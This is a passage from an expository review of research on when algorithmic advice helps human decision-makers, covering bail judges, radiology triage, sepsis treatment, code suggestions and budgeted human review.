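Consider cases of one kind on which she would choose the risky action unaided, and suppose that a share μ of those decisions are mistakes. If she gives up correct decisions with probability a, recommending "safe" introduces an expected loss of a(1 − μ)c₁. It also removes at least κaμc₂. The recommendation is sure to help, or at least do no harm, when:

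μ ≥ c₁ / (c₁ + κc₂)

The same reasoning gives a condition for recommending "risky". With costs of 1 and 3, the software should speak up only above these error rates:

| κ | Recommend "safe" if this share of her risky decisions are wrong | Recommend "risky" if this share of her safe decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% |

The software makes no recommendation if neither condition holds, and if both hold, it gives the one with the larger guaranteed improvement. At κ = 1, it recommends an action only when taking that action directly would beat the unaided decision. The same rule applies when Δ is so large that people accept every recommendation, because they then give up right decisions at the same rate as wrong ones.

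The proof also assumes that a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite action, that people accept at least some advice that would correct a mistake, and that those who receive no advice or ignore it decide at least as well as they would without the software. The last assumption could fail if people come to rely on the software and take less care when it gives no advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested different kinds of advice in an online experiment, in which 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, and the two together determined whether the applicant was good. All the engineers were good, so nobody needed advice about them. The researchers compared no advice with four algorithms:

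| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The best prediction for all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five types | 78.8% |
| The best prediction for non-engineers of that type | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five types | 80.1% |

The algorithm alone could have scored at most 76%. Silence improved the ordinary predictions, but not the advice designed for applicants people found hard to judge. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In theory the last algorithm was the best of the four, and a perfectly rational participant using it would have made only one mistake in 25. Real participants may have found it too complicated, since 376 of the 961 who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong.

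The minimax rule was not one of the algorithms in the experiment. When the researchers later applied it to the unaided decisions with κ close to zero, it produced one recommendation, to hire a personality type whose members were all good. The rule reproduced the most successful advice only at a high κ, and κ could not be inferred from the unaided decisions. Participants earned the same bonus for a correct decision whether or not they followed the advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when overruling the algorithm carries a penalty.

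### Audits and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess's institutional and psychological explanations for the penalty Δ lead to different predictions. If the penalty comes from audits and lawsuits, it should change when other people are watching. It should also be larger for risky decisions, because their failures are easier to see. For example, a manager has to explain a bad hire, but nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done.

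The mock-juror experiments and Kentucky's bail reform fit this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests it further with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and soon after it their decisions returned to normal. The timing suggests that scrutiny changes how closely judges follow the advice. But a judge seeking re-election may want to look tough on crime, and would then detain more high-risk defendants whatever the algorithm recommended.

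The psychological explanation is loss aversion, in which a loss relative to the recommended action weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. A radiologist who defies "safe" feels a loss of λc₂ if she misses pneumonia, but a gain of only c₁ if she is right. She therefore chooses as if the penalties were Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂. With λ = 2, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the penalties are 1 and 3, and the threshold after "safe" falls to 1/7, or about 0.143.

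The prediction from loss aversion is more specific than the institutional one. The two penalties must have the same ratio as the two error costs, so the values of 1 and 2 used earlier could not come from loss aversion alone. The effect should also appear when nobody is checking the decisions. Green and Chen (2019) and Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people follow a recommendation more closely if they see it before making a provisional judgement. This could be because the recommendation becomes a reference point, or because people look less carefully once they have an answer. The evidence for the institutional account is stronger, since neither finding isolates loss aversion and a stable dislike of losses would not explain why judges changed their behaviour around an election.

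### When the overrides are bad

In the model, a penalty does harm by stopping people from using what they know, which is a problem only if they use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) checked whether 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did so, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

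A lenient judge will usually see more defendants miss court or get arrested again, because she releases more of them. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the relationship between release and misconduct across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

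At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These results contradict the assumption that people interpret the evidence correctly. Someone who overrules the algorithm only when she has good reason should do at least as well as the algorithm on average. Most of these judges had extra information, such as aggravating factors in the case file, but used it badly. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

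The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. Some judges may still have had other aims, and a judge who showed mercy for reasons unrelated to misconduct would count as inaccurate.

If most overrides are bad, a penalty might reduce misconduct by discouraging them. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a similar benefit when the decision-maker and the designer disagree about how bad each error is. But a penalty would be a crude way to improve these judges' decisions.

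A penalty would deter the overrides that a judge feels least sure about, which may not be the worst ones. If the two types of error carry losses of 1 and 3, a penalty of 2 lowers the judge's threshold for detention from 0.25 to 0.167. A judge who puts the risk of misconduct at 10% will still release the defendant, which is a mistake if the true risk is 30%.

A penalty for overriding the algorithm would also deter the best judges. Angelova and colleagues found that strong and weak judges overrode it at similar rates and for similar defendants. The strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A court could not simply exempt the strong judges, because the estimates were too imprecise to identify individual ones reliably.

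The penalty would probably fall mainly on releases, because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The penalty would then lower the release rate, which the comparison with the algorithm held fixed. In the election study, the closest test of this idea, scrutiny made judges follow more recommendations to detain, but Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct rates. Training judges to use the information that the stronger ones rely on might do more good, but neither study tested this.

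### Two costs and two reasons for silence

α tends to make people ignore advice and Δ tends to make them follow it too much, so the two can justify withholding advice in different cases.

The break-even rule used one acceptance probability whether the radiologist was right or wrong. A good decision-maker is more likely to accept advice when she is wrong, and a large Δ weakens that selectivity. The made-up figures below show what this does to 100 contradictions on a yes-or-no question:

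| Prediction is right in | Radiologist | Accepts when she is wrong | Accepts when she is right | Errors corrected minus errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of contradictions | No penalty | 60% | 20% | 24 − 12 = +12 |
| 40% of contradictions | Heavy penalty | 90% | 80% | 36 − 48 = −12 |
| 90% of contradictions | No penalty | 60% | 20% | 54 − 2 = +52 |
| 90% of contradictions | Heavy penalty | 90% | 80% | 81 − 8 = +73 |
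| 90% of contradictions | Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 9 − 1 = +8 |

With α = 0.1, the effort of 100 contradictions outweighs the stubborn radiologist's gain of eight correct decisions, so the system should not give advice.

When the prediction is right in only 40% of contradictions, the radiologist who faces no penalty still benefits, because she rejects most of the bad advice. The radiologist who faces a heavy penalty accepts the bad advice, so the system should stay silent even if α is zero, and making the advice quicker to consider would not help her. The hospital would have to change what happens to people who overrule the software. For instance, it could have them record an independent reading first, which reduced the blame in one of the mock-juror experiments.

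When the prediction is right 90% of the time, the penalty makes advice more valuable by overcoming the decision-maker's reluctance to accept it. A hospital that removed the penalty would therefore need to reconsider when to advise her, and might have to accept that she rejects more good recommendations.

A radiologist can avoid both α and Δ only by accepting a flag without looking again. If she ignores the flag, she avoids α but still faces Δ if the patient turns out to be ill. If she weighs the flag and rejects it, she bears α and risks Δ.

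## How can a system tell whether its advice will help?

To know whether a prediction will help a radiologist with a scan, a hospital would have to compare what she decides with it and what she decides without it. Its records never contain both decisions for every scan. The hospital can't learn what she would have decided alone if the software shows its prediction before she has formed a view, or how she would have responded to a prediction that was withheld. Asking her to record her initial judgement solves only the first problem, so a selective adviser has to use other cases and other people to estimate how she would respond to a prediction she hasn't seen.

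### Learning from past decisions

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) trained an adviser on decisions that people had made without it. People estimated how likely a defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%. An existing algorithm supplied the predictions, and a second model learned when to show them.

The second model learned from 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier experiment. An estimate got the label "advise" if the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, which happened a third of the time, and "do not advise" otherwise. The model's inputs were the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's initial estimate. It could therefore use a disagreement between the two estimates to help predict which was closer to the truth, which TeamRules cannot do when it estimates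 q from the case alone.

Noti and Chen then recruited 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. Participants who received advice saw it after making their own estimate and could then revise it. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better:

| When participants saw the advice | Average score | Share of contradictory advice they adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
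| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was more accurate than their own estimate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

No real system could match the last row, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with the learned policy. But those people beat the algorithm when the score used the plain error instead of the squared error.

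The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants with constant advice wrongly flagged 38% of the defendants who kept their terms, compared with 23% for those with the learned policy. But those with the learned policy missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for those with constant advice. A court that worried mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

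The training label is easy to collect because it needs only the person's estimate, the algorithm's estimate and the outcome. Nobody has to see the advice, so the label doesn't capture how people respond to it. The model therefore learns to advise someone whenever the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than she is, even if she would ignore the advice.

That response also depends on how often the system gives advice. Participants adopted less than a third of the contradictory advice when the system always gave advice, and more than two-thirds when it gave advice at random times. Within the random group, people who received less advice followed it more often (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the "scarcity effect", though they caution that other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. A hospital that measured p while showing every prediction might therefore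 underestimate p for a system that gives advice on one scan in three.

Constant advice also changed people's initial judgements. Participants who received no advice estimated a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too. Those with the learned policy still estimated zero in 11.0% of cases.

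### When the best decision makes poor advice

If people follow advice only some of the time, a system may need to change what it recommends as well as when. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, studied sequences of decisions, such as the steps of a treatment. In their model, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what she usually does. Low adherence is common in practice. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time.

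Their paper illustrates the problem with a small abstract example, which we can read as a doctor's choice between two treatments. Her usual treatment leads to a recovery worth 1 in every later period. The new one brings an early benefit of 0.1 and then the same recovery if she follows it up correctly. If she falls back on her habits at the follow-up, the patient enters a lasting bad state worth −1 per period. Each period counts half as much as the one before. The usual treatment is worth 0.50, and the new one, carried out in full, is worth 0.55.

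| Chance that she follows each recommendation | Value of recommending the new treatment | Value of recommending the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.500 |

Below 95% adherence, recommending the better treatment does more harm than recommending nothing new, because the doctor sometimes starts it and then fails to follow it up. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, for any adherence level strictly between 0% and 100%, this loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem.

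The system can plan for what the doctor will actually do. It evaluates each recommendation by a weighted average of consequences, with weight θ on the recommended action and 1 − θ on her usual one, and then solves the problem by standard methods. The result is never worse than her usual practice, since the system can always recommend what she would have done. This requires good estimates of both θ and her habits. Ignoring adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return in a simulation of machine repair and up to 6.5% in a simplified model of drug dosing.

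Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that partial adherence reduces the benefit of advice but leaves the best recommendation unchanged when each decision stands alone, as with scans of different patients, and the doctor is equally likely to follow any recommendation. If she is more likely to follow some recommendations than others, the best one can change. For example, a treatment that improves her choice by 0.3 but that she would accept only 20% of the time has an expected gain of 0.06. A treatment that improves it by 0.2 and that she would accept half the time has an expected gain of 0.10, so it is the better recommendation.

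In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the chance that a person follows advice vary with the situation and the recommendation. They also let the system give no advice, which they call "defer" although the person still decides, and subtract a fixed penalty each time it advises. They proved that the best policy gives advice only when good advice from then on would add at least as much value as the penalty, compared with leaving the person alone for the rest of the task.

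One algorithm for learning someone's adherence starts by assuming that she will follow all of its advice. It plans its advice on that basis, then revises its estimates according to what she does. The starting assumption is optimistic because higher adherence can only raise the best achievable result. The system therefore keeps trying a promising recommendation until it has evidence that she won't follow it. In a hospital, doctors would have to put up with some useless advice while the system learned.

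Chen and colleagues tested their methods on simulated players of a simplified Flappy Bird, where a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One player chased stars and the other avoided walls. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per piece of advice, the system rarely gave advice where a player's habits already worked well, which was the part of the map with few walls for the star-chaser and the part with few stars for the wall-avoider. The simulated players followed most advice at a fixed rate of 90%, and real people are unlikely to be so consistent.

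### Measuring the effect of showing information

The adherence models derive the effect of advice from assumptions about how people respond. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect directly, with a method called Learning to Selectively Disclose. The system chooses whether to show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction, and the person always makes the decision.

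Let r₀(x) be the expected loss when people decide cases like x without the information, and r₁(x) the expected loss when they have it. The value of information is the difference:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

It is positive when the information helps and negative when it harms. The system also has a budget B, the largest share of cases on which it may show anything. Giacchetta and colleagues proved that the best policy shows the information when:

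VoI(x) ≥ max(0, q)

Here q is the value that only a share B of cases exceed. In effect, the threshold sets how much showing a prediction must help before the system shows it. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of scan. Showing the prediction would lower the error rate by 8, 5, 3 and 1 percentage points on four of them, and raise it on the other six. With a budget of 20%, the system shows predictions on the two kinds that benefit most. With a budget of 70%, it shows them only on the four kinds that benefit and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

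On a yes-or-no question, this method agrees with the break-even rule, except that it leaves out the reconciliation cost α. Its budget only limits how often the system interrupts. If advice has an effect only when people adopt it, and they accept right and wrong advice equally often, VoI(x) is the chance of a contradiction multiplied by p(2q − 1), where q is again the chance that the contradictory prediction is right. The method does not require separate estimates of p and q, and it also captures the information's other effects, such as confusing people.

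The value of information is a causal effect, like the effect of a drug, except that the "treatment" goes to the decision-maker and not to the case. Showing a prediction doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. Since nobody can decide the same case afresh both with and without the information, Giacchetta and colleagues use data in which different people decided each case under the two conditions. The difference in average loss between the conditions then gives VoI(x), under five assumptions. The examples of how they could fail are ours:

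| Assumption | How it could fail in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness: among similar cases, whether people saw the information is as good as random | Radiologists open the AI's result only when something looks odd |
| Positivity: every kind of case has some chance of being decided with the information and some chance of being decided without it | The software shows its result on every emergency scan |
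| Consistency: the recorded loss is the loss under the recorded condition | The log marks a result as shown, but the radiologist never opened it |
| No interference: a decision depends only on what the person saw on that case | False alarms in the morning make her ignore a flag in the afternoon |
| Exchangeability: the people who decide with and without the information come from the same population | Junior doctors get the software and senior ones do not |

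A hospital could secure most of these by randomly choosing which readers see the prediction on which scans. Randomisation does not remove interference, however, such as alert fatigue and the scarcity effect. The result is also an average over many people, so a hospital that follows it may show a prediction to a radiologist who never needs it, because most of her colleagues do.

To estimate the two losses, Giacchetta and colleagues split each one by the true answer. One model estimates how likely each answer is to be true, and others estimate how often people err when it is. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Without help, people miss 40% of fraudulent emails like it and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, so r₀ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. With a model's label, they miss 10% and wrongly flag 20%, so r₁ = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17. The label reduces the loss by only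 0.02, because it lowers the chance of missed fraud by 0.09 but raises the chance of a false alarm by 0.07.

### How much harm a bad estimate can do

A system that acts on estimates will sometimes show information that makes people worse. Let B̂ be the share of cases on which it shows the information, λ̂ its threshold, and ε the root-mean-square error of its estimates of VoI. Giacchetta and colleagues proved that:

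loss under the learned policy − loss if the system shows nothing ≤ ε√B̂ − λ̂B̂

The system can do harm only in cases where it shows something, so the bound shrinks as B̂ falls. A high threshold λ̂ also helps, because the system shows harmful information only when it has overestimated that information's value by more than λ̂.

With ε = 0.1, B̂ = 0.25 and λ̂ = 0.04, the bound is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. In the worst case, people would make four more errors per hundred decisions than if the system never showed them anything. The bound would rule out harm only if the estimates had a root-mean-square error of 0.02 or less, which is hard to achieve when the effects are themselves only a few percentage points. If the budget is large enough that the threshold falls to zero, the bound cannot rule out harm unless the estimates are perfect.

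A second bound limits the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one to ε√(B* + B̂), where B* is the share of cases in which the best policy would show the information. If B* is also 0.25, the bound is about 0.07.

### Results on emails and images

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the method on existing records of human decisions. One dataset had 1,000 emails to classify as legitimate or fraudulent, with a model's label as the help on offer. The other had 1,200 distorted images in 16 categories, where the help was a short list of likely categories. These are the approximate accuracies of people's decisions:

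| Policy | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the information | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Always show it | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Learned policy at its best budget | 0.81 (budget of 30%) | 0.86 (budget of 90%) |

The label made people worse at judging emails on average, but the learned policy selected emails on which the label helped. At budgets of 70% and above, the policy's threshold fell to zero and accuracy dropped slightly below that of people working alone, which is consistent with the bound.

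The gains over the better simple policy are small. The test set had 200 emails, so two percentage points is four emails, and picking the best of nine budgets after seeing the results slightly overstates the gain. For the images, the unaided and aided decisions came from separate experiments, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

In two further studies, 545 people each classified 20 emails or 20 images. Participants could request help in half of the conditions, and the learned policy decided when to give it in the others. Help was available on at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. On images, participants were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

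The policy may have done less well on emails because people resisted its help. On the emails the policy selected, participants' answers matched the label 85% of the time when the policy had supplied it, and 96% when they had asked for it. If participants in the policy group had followed every label they saw, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to follow advice they did not request. But people probably ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people follow advice more readily whether or not they asked for it.

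Both studies compared the learned policy with people's own choices. Neither included a group that always saw the help or a group that never saw it, so the evidence that showing help selectively works better than always or never showing it still comes from the earlier records.

### Why a hard case is not always a case for advice

A simpler policy would offer help whenever the model is uncertain, on the theory that these are the hard cases. Giacchetta and colleagues also tested this policy. On emails, accuracy was highest with no labels and fell steadily as the policy showed more.

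A model has little useful advice to give when it is uncertain. Suppose a classifier is 55% sure of its label for one email and 95% sure for another, and is right about that often. A person working alone is right 80% of the time on emails like the first and 60% on emails like the second. If the system offers advice only when it is uncertain, it risks replacing her judgement on the first email with a label that is right only 55% of the time, and it doesn't show her the label that would help on the second. Uncertainty is a better guide for deferral, because the person's answer then replaces the classifier's.

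Showing only confident predictions would solve this example, but the system would also interrupt her on easy emails she would have got right anyway. Both rules depend only on the model, but the benefit of advice also depends on her accuracy and how she responds to it. On images, the uncertainty rule did better, perhaps because people also struggled with the images that were hard for the model, but it matched the learned policy only when the budget let the system advise on 80% or more of the images.

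In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the model would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' choices. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, although doctors had said in earlier interviews that they most wanted help with complex cases.

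### Is acceptance the right target?

Software that suggests code faces the same choice thousands of times a day. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion saves a programmer time. It should stay hidden if the chance that she accepts it is below:

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code herself − time to edit the suggestion)

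If checking takes 10 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing the code takes 60 and editing the suggestion takes 20, the threshold is 11/40, or 27.5%.

The best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance alone. They used two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions from GitHub Copilot and accepted about a fifth of them. The system works in two stages. The first model uses the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and if these are enough to decide whether to show a suggestion, it decides before Copilot generates one. Otherwise Copilot generates the suggestion first, and a second model decides whether to show it.

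On past records, this method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 95%. At another setting, it could have hidden 53%, of which they had rejected 91%. The second setting would have hidden about one in five of the suggestions that programmers accepted. The acceptance rate would still have gone up, because the method would have hidden a larger share of the rejected suggestions than of the accepted ones.

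A system optimized for acceptance can therefore look better while helping less. It can also learn to make suggestions that are easy to accept. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and tested which opening portion of each solution their acceptance model ranked highest. When the model was given the first few lines of code, it ranked a fragment from the first fifth of the solution highest in more than 60 problems, and a single token (a word or part of one) highest in at least 40. The researchers note that this bias may come partly from Copilot's tendency to show short suggestions.

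Acceptance is a reasonable target for a system that suggests code if programmers reject most suggestions that would waste their time, although they often accept a suggestion before checking it. Acceptance is a poor target for diagnostic advice because people may readily accept advice that is wrong. If a radiologist accepts nearly everything for fear of overruling the software, a system that counts acceptances will rate nearly all its advice as good.

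Counting a rejection as a failure can also be wrong, because a programmer may reject a suggestion and still take an idea from it, as Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Advice that people neither accept nor reject

The break-even rule assumes that a person either adopts a contradictory prediction or keeps her own answer. The adherence models similarly assume that anyone who does not follow a recommendation falls back on her habits. She has no other choice when the question is yes-or-no, but many decisions have more options.

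In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues tested how 228 American critical care physicians use advice. Each physician chose treatments for up to six complex sepsis cases. Each treatment option combined an amount of fluid with a strength of blood-pressure drugs, and a panel of five experts had rated every option in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the model's single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. On one randomly chosen case, the physician saw no advice.

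| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommended treatment was optimal much less often than the physicians' own choices, so a system that compared the two accuracies would have withheld it. Yet physicians who saw it did at least as well as those without advice, and possibly better, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They did clearly better than physicians who saw options to avoid.

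Physicians could have produced this result just by accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but the treatments they chose suggest that they also used weak recommendations as starting points and improved on them. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians who chose a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Under poor advice, these neighbouring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

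The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence that physicians overcame bad advice. The rise in neighbouring choices under poor advice was not statistically significant on its own, though the difference between the two shifts was. The researchers also did not record what each physician would have chosen without seeing the recommendation, so they inferred the adjustment from group averages. A few physicians said the advice affected them less directly, by making them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if someone was "watching over me judging my decision".

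Adaptation is a problem for any rule that predicts the benefit of advice from its accuracy and the chance of acceptance. If a physician responds to advice by switching from a bad treatment to a good one that the system never mentioned, an accept-or-reject model counts this as a rejection and the advice as wasted. Comparing outcomes with and without the advice, as Giacchetta and colleagues do, would count the improvement whatever its cause.

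The comparison also has to cover the form of the advice, since the same sepsis model led to different decisions when the researchers presented its output differently. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats each way of presenting a prediction as a separate option. Its system learns from past records what final decisions and outcomes to expect from each option on a given case, without assuming a formula for how people respond. It then picks the option with the lowest expected loss, including a penalty for consulting the person, and can adjust to a new penalty without retraining.

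In three sets of tests, one with simulated human responses, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. It can only choose among ways of presenting advice that people have already used often enough to leave a record. A hospital with years of data on recommended treatments could not use that data to tell whether showing a list of options to avoid would help.

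## How should limited human effort be divided among cases?

The deferral rule and the break-even rule each apply to one case at a time and take the value of human effort as given. But a radiology department has a fixed number of reading hours, so time spent on one scan is unavailable for others. Whether a scan should get a radiologist's attention therefore depends on which other scans are waiting.

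### Four scans and four readings

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the chance that the algorithm gets case x wrong. Let e(x, k) be the chance that people get it wrong after giving it k units of effort, where a unit might be one doctor's reading or a fixed amount of time. The hospital chooses a set S of cases for the algorithm to decide alone and spreads a budget of B units over the remaining set T:

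minimise [ sum of g(x) over S ] + [ sum of e(x, kₓ) over T ], subject to [ sum of kₓ over T ] ≤ B

Under full automation, S contains every case. A hospital without software has every case in T, but it still has to decide which patients get a second opinion.

Suppose there are four scans and the radiologists have time for four readings. The algorithm's chances of error on the scans are 0.01, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.30. The radiologists' chance of error on any scan is 0.10 after one reading and 0.06 after two.

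If people read each of the four scans once, the expected number of errors is 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the algorithm decides all four, it is 0.48, so on these totals the hospital would reject the algorithm. But if the algorithm decides the first two scans and people read each of the other two twice, the expected number is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.15, still using four human readings.

Part of the improvement comes from giving each scan to the human or the algorithm, whichever is better at it. That alone, with one reading for each of the last two scans, would reduce the errors to 0.23. The rest comes from using the two readings the algorithm freed.

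With thousands of scans, the hospital needs a quicker method than comparing every possible division. Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by giving every case in T the same amount of effort. If there are c readings per case on average and the algorithm takes a share s of the cases, each remaining case gets c / (1 − s) readings. Starting from full automation, moving a case to people changes the expected loss by its triage score:

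τ(x) = e(x, c / (1 − s)) − g(x)

The hospital ranks the cases by this score, assigns the highest-scoring share s to the algorithm, and repeats the calculation for other values of s. In the example, where c = 1, setting s = 1/2 gives each remaining scan two readings, and the scores are 0.05, 0.04, −0.09 and −0.24. The algorithm keeps the first two scans, and moving the other two to people reduces the expected errors by 0.33, from 0.48 to 0.15.

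### A budget sets a price

The hospital can also solve this problem without giving every scan equal effort. Suppose each reading adds a penalty λ, measured in wrong decisions. For each scan separately, the hospital picks the smallest of g(x), e(x, 1) + λ, e(x, 2) + 2λ and so on. If these choices use exactly B readings in total, no other division of B readings can have fewer expected errors, because every such division has the same total penalty, λB, and the hospital's choices already minimize expected errors plus penalty.

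The hospital can therefore look for the price at which demand for readings matches the supply:

| Readings available | Best use | Expected errors | Price that leads to this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.48 | above 0.20 |
| 1 | one on the fourth scan | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| 2 | one each on the third and fourth | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 3 | two on one of these, one on the other | 0.19 | 0.04 |
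| 4 | two each on the third and fourth | 0.15 | below 0.04 |

When each extra reading of a scan helps less than the last, a scan gets another reading only while the error it removes outweighs the effort it takes. Suppose two readings are available and the first goes to the fourth scan. A second reading of that scan would remove 0.04 of error, while a first reading of the third scan would remove 0.05, so the remaining reading goes to the third scan.

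The simple rule can fail when a first reading helps only if a second follows. For example, the error on a scan might be 0.08 with the algorithm alone, 0.10 after one reading and 0.06 after two. The hospital therefore has to compare the combined effects of sets of readings, and here two readings reduce the error by 0.02, or 0.01 per reading.

This price plays the same role as the consultation fee β in the deferral rule. A hospital that knows how many readings its radiologists can do can set β from that limit instead of guessing it from salaries. β should then be higher on a busy day than on a quiet one, even though the radiologist's pay is the same on both.

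### Eye photographs and mammograms

Raghu and colleagues tested triage on diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina and can cause blindness. The task was to decide from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade, which served as the correct answer.

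Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Doctors were still less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5% of the photographs. The best triage reduced the error to roughly 3.5%, so leaving every case to the algorithm would have been a mistake even though it was better on average.

To predict which photographs these were, Raghu and colleagues trained one network to estimate the doctors' chance of error and another to estimate the algorithm's. Ranking the photographs by the difference between these estimates gave better results than using the doctors or the algorithm alone. Ranking them by the true error rates, which a hospital would not know in advance, gave much better results still. They concluded that work on predicting errors might improve results more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy.

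The algorithm made no errors on a group containing 44% of the photographs when they were ranked this way, compared with 35% when they were ranked by the algorithm's own uncertainty. A hospital that considers a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's could still automate cases like these. In the four-scan example, even if an algorithm's errors counted five times as much, its loss on the first scan would be 0.05, compared with 0.06 for two human readings.

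This early demonstration simulated extra effort on a photograph by averaging more of the grades that doctors had already given it. No doctor graded a set of only difficult photographs, which might be more tiring or might lead doctors to expect disease everywhere.

Breast screening provides evidence from practice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that European Union guidelines recommend that two radiologists independently read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this standard or to triage, in which software scored each mammogram for risk. In the triage group, two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one radiologist read each of the rest.

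Radiologists in the triage group made 44% fewer readings. They found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. The trial shows that a screening programme can move effort between cases without finding fewer cancers. It can't show how much of the improvement came from triage, because the radiologists also saw the software's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas. It also didn't test fully automating the easy cases, since a radiologist read every scan.

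### When cases have to wait

A budget of four readings for four scans assumes that all the scans are available at the start. On a social media platform, posts arrive continuously and reviewers come and go. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

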